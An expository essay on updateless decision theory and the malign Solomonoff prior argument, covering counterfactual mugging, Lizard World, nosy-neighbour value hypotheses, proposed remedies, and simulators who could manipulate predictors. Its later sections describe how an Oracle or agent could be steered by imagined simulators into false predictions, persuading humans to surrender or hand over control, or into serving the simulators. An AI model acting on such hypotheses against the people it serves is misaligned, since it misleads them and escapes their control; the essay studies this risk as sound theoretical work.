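An updating agent can sometimes rule out a strange hypothesis by observing something that contradicts it. For example, a single reward after the wrong button press refutes the hell hypothesis in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives up part of this protection. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible series of observations. It ranks policies by their expected utility under its prior, which it never updates.

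LessWrong's introduction, *Updateless Decision Theory*, presents the theory as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's preferences at one time conflict with its preferences at another. For example, someone might set an alarm for six o'clock and then keep pressing the snooze button. An agent that chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it avoids this problem.

### Counterfactual mugging

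The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You hear about the game only when Omega tells you the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

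An updating agent refuses, because it knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring it nothing. UDT compares the policies as they looked before the toss. If we count each dollar as one unit of utility, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth 0, so UDT pays.

Nesov points out that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. An agent using UDT does what you would have bound yourself to do, without the contract. The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays either way always ends up $9,900 ahead, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

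### How UDT uses what it sees

UDT still uses evidence to choose actions. Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability 0.75 to seeing a sign that offers $5 for pressing a red button, and 0.25 to seeing one that offers $5 for pressing a green button. Its best policy is to press whichever button the sign names. After seeing the green sign, the agent still gives the red-sign possibility three times as much weight, but it presses green because its choice now has no effect in the red-sign case.

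We can separate the two influences on a UDT agent's choice. Let o be everything the agent has observed. Doing A after o, instead of B, changes the policy's expected utility by

P(o) × D + X.

Here P(o) is the prior probability of observing o, and D is the difference in expected utility between the two acts, as an updating agent would calculate it after seeing o. X is the difference the choice makes to utility in possibilities where the agent doesn't see o, weighted by their prior probabilities. The formula follows from the definition of expected utility. In the signs example, X is zero, so UDT and the updating agent choose alike. For paying in the counterfactual mugging, P(o) = 0.5, D = −100 and X = 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, so the total is again 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950.

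If o rules out a hypothesis, that hypothesis drops out of D but can still contribute to X. Even a small contribution may be enough to change the agent's choice, because P(o) shrinks with every detail the agent observes.

### Omega's opposite

Nesov's calculation assumes that the prior contains only Omega's game. A commenter on his post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to playing Omega's game, paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p. A UDT agent therefore pays only if p is below about 0.33.

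In a later thread, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one participant accepted that an agent with a broad prior would pay only because beings like Omega are more likely to exist than their opposites. Another replied that a thought experiment tests one feature of a theory, so we can stipulate that there are no opposites. The thread's starter asked why an agent that may update on having met Omega shouldn't also update on the coin flip, and added that if the agent may not update on having met Omega, only its original prior matters.

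The dilemma seems right for an agent with a broad prior. The agent might still have reason to pay, because a program that describes No-mega has to describe Omega's game and add No-mega's reaction to it. If the addition takes 100 bits, No-mega has about 2^−100 of Omega's weight.

### Lizard World

The decision theorist Abram Demski describes a more troublesome possibility in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose an agent assigns prior probability q to being in Lizard World and 1 − q to being on Earth, where it will play Omega's game. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They reward any agent with L if its policy matches an updating agent's, ignoring how it responds to their offer. An agent that would pay Omega on Earth gets nothing from them.

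Paying is worth 4,950 on Earth and refusing is worth L in Lizard World, so UDT refuses when

qL > (1 − q) × 4,950.

If q is 0.5, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If q is one in a million, the reward has to exceed 999,999 × $4,950, or about $4.95 billion.

The agent then sees that it is on Earth. An updating agent would lower q to zero and ignore the lizards. UDT keeps the original q, because the lizards' reward depends on what the agent would do on Earth and therefore counts towards X.

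An updating agent would refuse Omega too, so the failure is easier to see if the lizards instead reward agents that would never eat an apple on Earth. If the lizard hypothesis has the same prior as the apple god, 0.02, and the lizards offer the same reward, 1, UDT gives up apples for life. An updating agent with the same prior sees no lizards and goes on eating apples.

The inequality also assumes that every agent on Earth will meet Omega. Suppose the prior probability of being on Earth and playing his game is only one in a trillion. Lizards with a probability of one in a million could then make the agent refuse by offering about half a cent. On LessWrong's summary page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, Demski makes the general point that UDT works well in a well-defined problem with a high prior probability, but in some senses doesn't learn.

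### Dai's question

Dai, commenting on Demski's post, asked how UDT's problem differed in principle from that of an updating agent with a high prior for the apple god. Dai also asked why a reasonable prior, which would presumably give such gods little weight, wouldn't solve both problems.

Demski answered that UDT has both problems and that Lizard World is the harder one. He had originally written about imaginary gods, but changed them to lizards to keep the two problems separate. He argued that an updating agent has three ways to deal with heaven/hell hypotheses, and that none of them helps UDT with Lizard World.

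UDT's additional exposure is to worlds that its observations have already ruled out. For an agent that updates, evidence can lower the probability of a heaven/hell hypothesis, whereas only the lizards' prior probability matters to UDT. This difference doesn't apply to the apple god, because no observation rules him out. X is therefore zero, and the two agents make the same choice.

Simplicity penalties count against a hypothesis that adds a god to our own world, but Demski doubts that they do much to exclude Lizard World. If the lizards reward behaviour in many worlds at once, the program that describes them doesn't have to single out Earth. If that program takes 500 bits, and describing Earth and the agent's situation there takes 1,000, Lizard World starts with 2^500 times as much weight as the ordinary Earth hypothesis.

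Demski adds that bounded utility makes this less worrying. If the lizards have a total reward of 1 to give and divide it equally among 2^500 worlds, Earth's share is 2^−500, which exactly offsets their advantage in weight. Even if they give the whole reward only to agents that obey in every world, the bound helps, because the agent must compare that reward with everything it would give up in all those worlds. If the agent loses 0.01 by obeying in each world, and the worlds have a total prior probability of one half, it gives up 0.005 in expectation to gain 2^−500.

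An updating agent can learn sensible expectations from direct feedback about the value of its options. Such feedback can also change what a UDT agent does in situations that have no effect on other branches (possible courses of events), but it can't reduce the prior weight of the lizards.

Dai still thought the difficulty had more to do with philosophy than with learning, since we haven't worked out what our priors should be. Demski agreed that the two were close. A better prior would help, but for UDT it must give the lizards a weight that is small compared with the prior probability of the agent's own situation, which may itself be tiny.

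### Lizards on the other side

Another commenter objected that UDT would obey the lizards only if the worlds that reward an act outweighed the "Anti-Lizard-Worlds" that punish it. Demski conceded that he had been overstating his case, but he still didn't expect everything to cancel out. He now claimed that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably face many situations in which other possibilities influence it more than what it knows about its own branch, unless somebody designed the prior to deal with this problem.

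The concession matters because we can't say which lizards the agent will obey, if any, without knowing how the opposed worlds balance. But exact cancellation needs a symmetry that most priors lack. Suppose the lizards who reward refusing Omega have a probability of one in a million, and those who punish it by the same amount have a probability of 0.9 in a million. The reward needed to make UDT refuse then rises tenfold, to about $49.5 billion. An updating agent that sees neither kind of lizard can ignore both, but UDT must always account for the remaining imbalance.

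### Nosy neighbours

A similar problem arises when an agent is uncertain about what to value. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines that humans build a superintelligent machine before they know whether their true values favour puppies or rainbows. They give each a probability of one half. The machine will find out which is right within three seconds of starting up, and it can then fill the universe with either. Filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Puppies are harder to maximise, so filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if humans value puppies. Filling it with the wrong one is worth 0.

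If each set of values applies only to the world in which it is correct, the best policy is to learn which set is correct and act on it, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows is better if each set of values applies to both worlds, so that humans who value rainbows would want them just as much in the world where humans value puppies. That policy produces rainbows in both worlds, which is worth 200 if rainbows are correct, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 = 100.

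| Policy | Values apply to one world | Values apply equally to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans value | 95 | 95 |

In the second case, UDT makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to the mathematician Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor.

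The effect depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. If, under each hypothesis, what happens in the other world counts for a fraction k of what happens in its own, always making rainbows has an expected utility of 50 + 50k, while learning still scores 95. Always making rainbows is therefore better only if k is above 0.9. If puppies were worth 50 instead of 90, learning would score 75 and k would only need to be above 0.5. The goal that needs fewer resources therefore has an advantage that grows with the difference in resources needed.

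Demski argues that an agent can value puppies in a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. For example, somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds, or good approximations to them. People already have values like these if they care what happens in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical model of cells on a grid, even when nobody runs it.

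A commenter replied that always making rainbows is right. If each hypothesis assigns the same values whichever world we're in, there is no point in finding out which one it is, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the 50–50 split represented our actual preferences. But if it represents our uncertainty about values that are definitely one or the other, then making rainbows when we value puppies is an avoidable catastrophe. Always making rainbows does maximise expected utility, since 100 is more than 95. But Demski wants a guarantee of a decent result whichever hypothesis is true, and maximising expected utility doesn't provide one.

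### Does the agent have a good reason?

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* ends with an argument between Demski and an imaginary critic who thinks UDT is doing nothing wrong. The critic says UDT has a good reason to depart from the best play in its own branch, since it does so only when it expects to gain more in another branch. In the critic's view, an agent has nothing better to trust than its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The critic also cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, according to which an agent that rates sets of beliefs by the decisions they lead to will rate its own beliefs highest.

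Demski replies that "prior reason" is not "good reason". When we set up a decision problem, we assume the prior describes the situation correctly, but a broad prior is full of nonsense. Levinstein's result is also limited to rival beliefs that the agent can write out in detail. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same about her own future beliefs.

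Demski then asks the critic which prior humans should give a UDT machine. Suppose humans had narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, one so bad that giving it even half the weight would lead to catastrophe. The critic agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is correct and stop using the other. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse. This is a good argument for anyone still choosing a prior, but it gives an agent that already follows UDT with a fixed prior no reason to change, because by that prior the lizards' reward is worth having.

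An earlier proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), lets an updateless agent revise its prior and reconsider its commitments when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of. An ideal agent with a Solomonoff prior already includes every computable possibility, so this wouldn't stop the lizards from influencing its choices. A less than ideal agent that had never thought of the lizards might become aware of them, and revising its prior could then expose it to their influence.

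### Updating late

Demski's simplest remedy is to let the agent update after a delay. Under a principle he calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time t applies UDT with the probabilities it would have after updating on its observations up to an earlier time f(t). The delay can be long, but f(t) must grow without limit. Once f(t) passes the moment when the agent saw that it was on Earth, the lizards no longer affect its choices.

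Demski illustrates the principle with an Omega who comes back every week to ask for $100 over the same coin toss. UDT pays forever. An agent that updates a year late would pay for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then stop. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $520,000. It would keep paying an Omega who tossed a new coin each week, because the latest toss would never be a year old. Some readers thought that paying forever on a single toss was fine, and Demski agreed that Lizard World makes the better case for learning.

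Eventual Learning brings back some of the dynamic inconsistency that UDT was supposed to remove. Before the delay ends, the agent values each further year of payments at 52 × $4,950 = $257,400, ignoring discounting, so it has a reason to bind itself to keep paying. Demski's critic concludes that such an agent would rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had shown UDT itself would avoid self-modification, and that he expected an agent with a broad prior to modify itself out of ignorance.

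A property "tiles" if agents that have it preserve it in their future selves and successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. A commenter on an earlier post by Demski had questioned an assumption that such results may need. A person who programs a machine to act in a certain way probably decides much as other people do, while a superintelligence facing the same choice a thousand years later probably decides more as other superintelligences do. From the person's point of view, letting the machine choose for itself may therefore be a mistake, even if both follow UDT. Demski thought that ruling this out would be a big assumption, but about what he would expect to need.

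### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also suggests choosing a policy as if the hypotheses were parties negotiating over it, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. In his toy example, you start with $500 and Omega will visit you five times about the same coin toss. You choose the policy that maximises the product of your final wealth under heads and your final wealth under tails, rather than their average. This is the Nash bargaining solution when each side would get nothing if the talks failed.

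| Times you pay | Final wealth if heads | Final wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best bargain is to pay twice, whereas ordinary UDT would pay all five times. This result assumes that both sides would otherwise have nothing. If they could keep their $500, the tails side would only lose by paying and would never agree. Demski acknowledges that this makes the bargaining idea hard to apply directly to counterfactual mugging, and he imagines the payments as part of a larger deal.

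*Geometric UDT* makes the proposal more definite by using an updating agent's policy as the fallback. The chosen policy maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. With fully nosy puppies and rainbows, the fallback is worth 100 if rainbows are correct and 90 if puppies are. Every extra rainbow means fewer puppies, so no policy improves on both numbers. The machine therefore can't fill both worlds with rainbows. Guaranteeing the fallback lowers expected utility by 5 units compared with UDT.

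The same rule protects an agent from lizards who object to apples. An updating agent on Earth eats apples, and giving them up would gain nothing under the Earth hypothesis. The rule does worse with Demski's original lizards, who want the agent to follow the updating policy. The fallback already gives them that, so they lose if the agent pays Omega. They can therefore veto any bargain that includes paying, even if their prior probability is one in a trillion.

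Demski describes a more general version of this problem, in which two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. Anything that helps one hurts the other, so they can't both gain and the product of the gains can't rise above zero. The rule is then indifferent between the fallback and changes that would benefit every other hypothesis. Opposed lizards would cancel out under expected utility, but here they stop the bargaining. In a very broad prior, every hypothesis about values might have an exact opposite. Demski suggests looking for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that the policy must satisfy, but he doesn't say how to choose its members without already knowing which hypotheses are strange.

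### Limiting the links between branches

We could also keep UDT and restrict the prior, so that what an agent does in one branch can't keep affecting another forever. Demski compares this to assuming that the world contains no traps, which makes learning easier to study even though some traps are real. His critic objects that, unless reality also limits the links between branches, the restriction amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out Lizard Worlds. But he suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links at a time, and so might satisfy some limit of this kind automatically. Even if he is right, lizards could still control a choice through just one link.

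Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of learning agents, proposed a different division in a December 2025 comment on the post. She argues that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly updateless, and that we should be updateless about physics but learn about logic. On this view, an agent would keep paying an Omega who had tossed a coin but would eventually stop paying one who had used a digit of π, because the digit is a mathematical fact that could not have been different.

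Kosoy's division has some formal work behind it in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which develops a decision theory whose hypotheses cover physical states and the results of computations together. But Lizard World seems to be a physical possibility, so the division alone wouldn't remove it. The division may also be hard to draw, since someone who reads a digit of π off a calculator learns a mathematical fact by observing a physical object. Kosoy believes that her theory's requirement that an agent's long-run regret vanish implies something like Eventual Learning, but she describes a proof as future work.

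*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent of this general kind in simulations of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box or also take a transparent box containing $1. A predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent box. The agent consistently chose the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was lower. But the agent had full information about the rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether such an agent could start from a broad prior, learn that it faces Newcomb's problem and ignore implausible hypotheses.

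## Could simulators give strange hypotheses a consistent direction?

Nearly every strange hypothesis so far has had an obvious opposite. Some god might reward apple eaters, and some world might punish whatever the lizards reward. Opposites rarely cancel exactly, but we have had no reason to expect the remainder to favour any particular kind of act. Paul Christiano suggested a reason in 2016. He argued that much of the Solomonoff prior's weight may belong to programs that contain intelligent beings, some of whom would try to influence agents that rely on the prior. The beings' aims would then determine which acts these hypotheses favour, and those aims need not be balanced by opposite ones.

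Christiano concluded that the prior is "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument and collects the main objections to it.

### From short programs to false predictions

Suppose we use the Solomonoff prior to predict what someone will type next. Several programs would predict it correctly. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have built a simulation of ours, and picks out the typing from that simulation. A program that runs a whole universe can have more weight than one that runs only the Earth, because a universe may have simpler starting conditions and the prior ignores running time.

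Very short programs can simulate universes with rich behaviour. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written Conway's Game of Life in a few bytes in some languages. Xu guesses that 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, would be enough for the game, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and a rule for reading data from one cell. The starting pattern is the least well supported part of this estimate. Xu thinks one would fit in an 8-by-8 square, but his closest example is a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game.

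Intelligent beings in such a universe could discover that their physics is simple. They would know that a program running their universe has noticeable weight in the prior, and that its output affects the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. That program is too complicated to have much weight, so the beings would look for simpler rules for reading out data and try to control what those rules output.

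Some of them might also care what happens in other universes. If agents elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions, these beings, the simulators, could simulate such an agent, work out what it will observe, and output that. Their program would then fit the agent's evidence as well as the true physics does, so updating would not change the odds between the two. When an important decision came, the simulators would output something else, chosen so that an agent who expected it would do what they wanted.

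A program that predicts well and then departs from the truth need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because it doesn't have to describe the departure. It contains only some physics and a rule for reading out data. Running that physics produces simulators who plan to mislead us, much as a short program for our own physics would produce wars without describing any.

### Counting the bits

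The simulators matter only if their hypothesis is nearly as short as the ordinary one, or shorter. The table uses invented numbers to compare two hypotheses about the data from a camera.

| What the hypothesis has to settle | Ordinary physics | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' physics and starting conditions | none | 120 bits |
| A way of reading out data that they can control | none | 40 bits |
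| That they decide to attempt this | none | 10 bits |
| Our physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which data in our universe to output | 600 bits | 380 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 950 bits |

The simulators choose a target, so their program doesn't spell out our physics or the camera's position. If they would make that choice with probability 2^−780, the penalty to the hypothesis is 780 bits. The penalty for deciding to attempt the project at all is 10 bits if about one civilisation in a thousand would do so.

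The simulators' advantage comes from the table's row on which data to output. The ordinary hypothesis must specify the camera among all the places where a program could read data, including the insides of stars. The simulators ignore stars, because nobody there is making decisions. This saves 220 bits, while specifying the simulators takes only 170, so their hypothesis gets 2^50 (about a million billion) times as much weight as the true, ordinary hypothesis. If it saved only 150 bits, the simulators' hypothesis would be 20 bits longer than the ordinary one and have about a millionth of its weight. A prior that used fewer bits to specify location would also shrink the advantage.

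Xu guesses that simulators would care only about agents whose version of the prior gives the simulators' own universe a large weight, perhaps one universe in a million or a billion, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, less than the 128 bits in Xu's 16-byte universe. The rest would have to come from ignoring places where nobody uses the prior. That could easily be enough, since Xu thinks an agent's evidence about its own situation amounts to at least a megabyte, or eight million bits, although most of those bits count equally against both hypotheses and nobody has a good estimate of the difference.

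A program could also search directly for data that feed into important decisions, without containing any simulators. It would get the same saving and would contain no one trying to mislead. If it is shorter than a program for a universe whose inhabitants have to evolve and then work out which data those are, it gets most of the weight and the danger largely disappears.

### A critic changes his mind

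Cole Wyeth, who extended AIXI with Hutter, used to reject the malign prior argument. He thought that if the Solomonoff prior gives weight to simulators, that is probably correct, and we should do the same. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that conversations with other researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior is mistaken.

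Anyone who makes a prediction knows that some part of the universe, such as a brain or a computer, is doing the predicting. The Solomonoff prior doesn't include this knowledge, so it gives no special weight to data that reach a predictor. Under this prior, it is a surprising coincidence that the data come from a robot's camera. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain the coincidence, so the simulator hypothesis gains probability even though no explanation was needed.

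Wyeth compares this to a bad argument for God. A thinker reflects that he could easily have been a rock, concludes that some other thinking being must have made the universe with him in mind, and sets out to discover what it wants. Wyeth used to believe that Solomonoff's method would never lead to this mistake. He now believes it would give the argument more weight than we should.

He also reports a comparison by Wei Dai in which the simulators live under the same physics as we do. Both hypotheses then include that physics. The ordinary one adds our starting conditions and a pointer to our planet, while the rival adds the simulators' starting conditions and a pointer to one of their simulations. The two could easily be close in length, because the simulators' technology and plans develop from their starting conditions and need no extra code.

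### Do rival simulators cancel out?

Simulators who want different things might cancel out each other's influence if as many favour an act as oppose it, and simulators who foresaw this might not bother trying to influence us. Xu answers that weight falls so quickly with description length that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. Suppose the simplest simulators who want us to do X take 120 bits to specify and the simplest who want the opposite take 125. The second group has 1/32 of the first group's weight, so it cancels only about 3 per cent of the first group's influence. Simulators with different values would probably also care about different decisions, so many would face no opposition.

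Simulators in 100 equally simple universes could have conflicting aims without cancelling out one another's influence. Xu suggests that those in each universe could intervene in any given decision with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise predict honestly. There would then be about a 37 per cent chance that exactly one universe's simulators intervene, unopposed. The simulators might also agree to all push in one direction that suits them on average.

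This reply works best for an ideal agent, which can run every program and see who intervenes. An agent with limited computing power has to guess what the simulators want. One reader of Wyeth's post argued that it can't guess this, because the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is, by itself, compatible with any values the simulators might have. Wyeth answered that the values of such civilisations may have regularities that "push in a common direction".

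David Matolcsi proposes in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that all simulators, whatever they value, would gain if we handed power to a machine that works out what likely simulators want and serves them. The proposal is plausible because it doesn't depend on knowing any particular simulator's aims. It gives the strange hypotheses a consistent direction in decisions about who holds power, but not in a choice between an apple and a pear.

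### Could the simulators manage it?

The Solomonoff prior is not computable, so neither the simulators, who live inside a program, nor anyone in the computable universes they search can calculate it. At most, the simulators will find agents who use an approximation. A practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, because nobody can wait for an entire universe to run before making a prediction. The simulators' program is short but extremely slow, so they may have very little influence over the approximations agents use, even if they can influence the ideal prior.

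This is a serious objection to Xu's version of the argument, in which the simulators search for universes that use the prior, but it is less serious if a program can reason about simulators without running their universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post that builds on Christiano's argument, notes that a program could estimate in the abstract how likely we are to be under alien influence, and that such reasoning could be compact and fast. The simulators also don't need exact knowledge of the prior, just as a job applicant can guess what will impress an employer without being able to simulate the employer's brain.

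A reader of Wyeth's post preferred a computable version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. This version keeps a similar guarantee of accuracy relative to the predictors it includes. Another reader pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude programs that simulate our own universe, so the method would have to rely on shortcuts, and some of those might be predictors with their own goals.

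Nobody inside a program can see its output, so the simulators would also have to guess which parts of their universe the program reads. The simplest rules might start reading long before anyone had evolved. Xu replies that a later starting point adds little complexity if it has a short description, and that the ordinary hypothesis has to specify a starting point too. The simulators could also send their data through many likely channels at once. Simulating other civilisations would take resources they might prefer to use for themselves, but they would need fewer resources per target if they had many targets.

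Wyeth lists more conditions. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify. The simulators need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other universes, though Wyeth suspects that such an interest may be a philosophical mistake. Our own universe has to be computable, and preferably simple. We also have to be able to reason about the simulators well enough for them to influence us. None of these conditions seems impossible, but each one that fails in most universes lengthens the hypothesis. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

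### What repeated testing can do

A simulators' hypothesis is harmless unless it makes a false prediction at some point, and when that prediction fails, the hypothesis loses its weight.

With the numbers in the table, the true hypothesis has a weight of about 2^−1000, so by the theorem on mixtures the prior's total extra log loss can never exceed 1,000 bits. Just before a departure, the agent gives the truth a probability of about 2^−50, so the mistake adds 50 bits to its log loss. Simulators can therefore fool it this badly at most 20 times. A weather forecaster could tolerate that many errors, but one false prediction may be enough for the simulators if it persuades the agent to hand over control of something important. The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so simulators could predict honestly for centuries and then mislead the agent on a single decision.

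Wyeth argues that the problem nevertheless eases with time. If the simulators intervene only at moments with short descriptions, those moments must become rarer, because there are only so many short descriptions. For instance, about two million programs are 20 bits or shorter, so at most two million moments can have descriptions that short. But if one such moment came every hour, they would take nearly 240 years to run out.

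Dai suggested that simulators could abandon each simulation once its departure failed to happen in the real world, then start another from a history in which nobody had intervened. He thought their combined weight would then never fall. Under a fixed prior, however, all the hypotheses that ever depart from the truth have a finite total weight, and each failed prediction removes some of it. The weight of those yet to depart must therefore eventually shrink towards zero, while the true hypothesis keeps its initial weight. But the shrinkage could come long after the decisions that matter.

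Threats are harder to test than false predictions. If the simulators threaten to punish disobedience and the agent obeys, it never finds out whether they would have carried out the threat. The hell environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior goes untested for the same reason, but the simulator hypothesis also explains why such a hell would exist.

### The argument without the Solomonoff prior

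Matolcsi argues that the Solomonoff prior isn't essential. He imagines an Oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the outcome in ten years, first if humanity goes to war and then if it gives in. By any ordinary calculation, war would turn out better.

The Oracle, however, reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take little computing power. Civilisations that wanted to influence Oracles might run millions of these for every real decision, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It also reasons that human values are unusual and that most simulators would side with the aliens. These simulators would show it a satisfied President if it advised surrender and a dissatisfied one if it advised war. The Oracle therefore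 predicts that surrender will please the President, and humanity surrenders.

This version depends on how many simulations civilisations run rather than on program length, and we know little about either. Counting simulations also stops making sense in an infinite universe, where there may be infinitely many simulated Oracles and infinitely many real ones. We then need some way to weight them, such as the Solomonoff prior. Under that prior, a single simulation can outweigh reality if it is in an easily specified place in a simple universe.

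Excluding simulations from the prior wouldn't be enough to stop the aliens from interfering. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes "zoos", real planets that aliens make look like Earth and then influence with tiny machines. If there are many zoos for every natural Earth, a predictor that has ruled out being in a simulation still has reason to expect interference.

### False predictions and pleasing the simulators

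The malign prior argument contains two claims that need separate answers. The first, about belief, is that an agent's prior may lead it to predict things that won't happen. The Oracle reports what it expects to see, without fearing the simulators or wanting to please them, and humanity suffers by relying on the report. The second, about choice, is that an agent may change its behaviour to suit the simulators if it thinks they will reward or punish it.

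Both appear in a story in Vanessa Kosoy's review of Xu's post. Someone wakes without memories and learns that seven wizards, who call her the Holy One, have summoned her to save their world. She wonders why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea, and concludes that simulators must have singled out her point of view. In one ending, she sets out to do what the simulators want, and in the other, she expects them to change the world around her. Kosoy uses the story to argue that the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior to any powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations.

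A reader replied that no argument of this kind would persuade him to harm his family. Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that the simulators would send them all to heaven if he harmed them and to hell if he didn't. Harming them would then resemble surgery, and people have done terrible things because they believed a god demanded it. The reader answered that he couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in such an argument. That is sensible for a person, but an agent that maximises expected utility may need far less confidence to act on one.

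How probable a simulation hypothesis must be to control an agent's choices depends on what the agent values. Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a simulation that will end soon, perhaps with a "Thank you" message in the sky, but he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because money would be worthless to him if he won. He acts mostly as if he were in the real world, because his decisions would have much larger effects there.

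The reversal inequality shows why this can work. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, where pleasing the simulators is worth 1 unit. If it is in the real world, the ordinary choice is worth a million units more. Pleasing the simulators then has an expected gain of 0.999 units and an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, so the agent makes the ordinary choice. The simulators could reverse this by offering a reward of more than about 1,001 units, perhaps in their own universe, which might be much larger than ours.

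This defence doesn't help an agent like AIXI, which cares only about its own rewards. A simulated reward counts for as much as a real one, so the agent has no larger stake in the real world to outweigh the simulators' offer. If the simulators control rewards worth 1 and the ordinary advantage is 0.01, they control the choice once their probability exceeds about 1 per cent. The defence also doesn't help people who rely on an Oracle, because they asked for probabilities and the Oracle left out the stakes. Matolcsi considers this the main mistake in his story.

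Weighting each possibility by its importance could also go wrong if designers built in a mistaken measure. Aliens could then give their zoo planets access to some region of space that the measure overrates. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* preferred to give the agent the correct utility function and let it weigh the stakes itself. But if the agent has to learn that function by watching a human teacher, simulators who corrupt its predictions about the teacher can corrupt its values too. The agent then chooses badly because of a false belief, even though it never tries to please anyone.

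### Refusing to be influenced

A reader of Wyeth's post suggested that if an agent decided never to give simulators what they want, they would have no reason to simulate it. Another reader objected that an agent can't simply set its beliefs aside. To judge whether refusing will work, the agent needs a model of its situation, which comes from the prior that the simulators have already influenced.

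The objection shows that refusal can't cure false predictions. A pure predictor has nothing to refuse, and it can't tell which of its beliefs the simulators caused. Refusal is more promising when the agent is choosing how to act. An updateless agent considers how its policy affects whether the simulators create simulations at all, whereas an updating agent that believes it is already in a simulation may see no point in refusing.

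Simulators who can't tell agents apart in advance will respond to how agents behave in general. Suppose each simulation uses 1 unit of their resources and an obedient agent is worth 100 units to them. Simulating is then worthwhile if more than 1 per cent of agents obey, so one agent's refusal does little to deter them if 2 per cent of the others obey. Xu describes a similar hope, that every civilisation will notice the danger and stop using the Solomonoff prior for decisions, which would leave simulators with nothing to influence. He concedes that this fails if some civilisations don't notice, or have so much computing power that they start relying on a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover it.

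## Can a better prior remove the problem?

The Solomonoff prior penalises a hypothesis only for the length of its description. A mugger can therefore multiply the payoff he promises while barely reducing the probability of his claim, and a hypothesis in which simulators run an entire universe incurs no penalty for the computation required. We could keep expected utility and use a prior that also penalises other features, such as the number of people an agent can affect, the time a computation takes, or the difficulty of locating the agent in its world.

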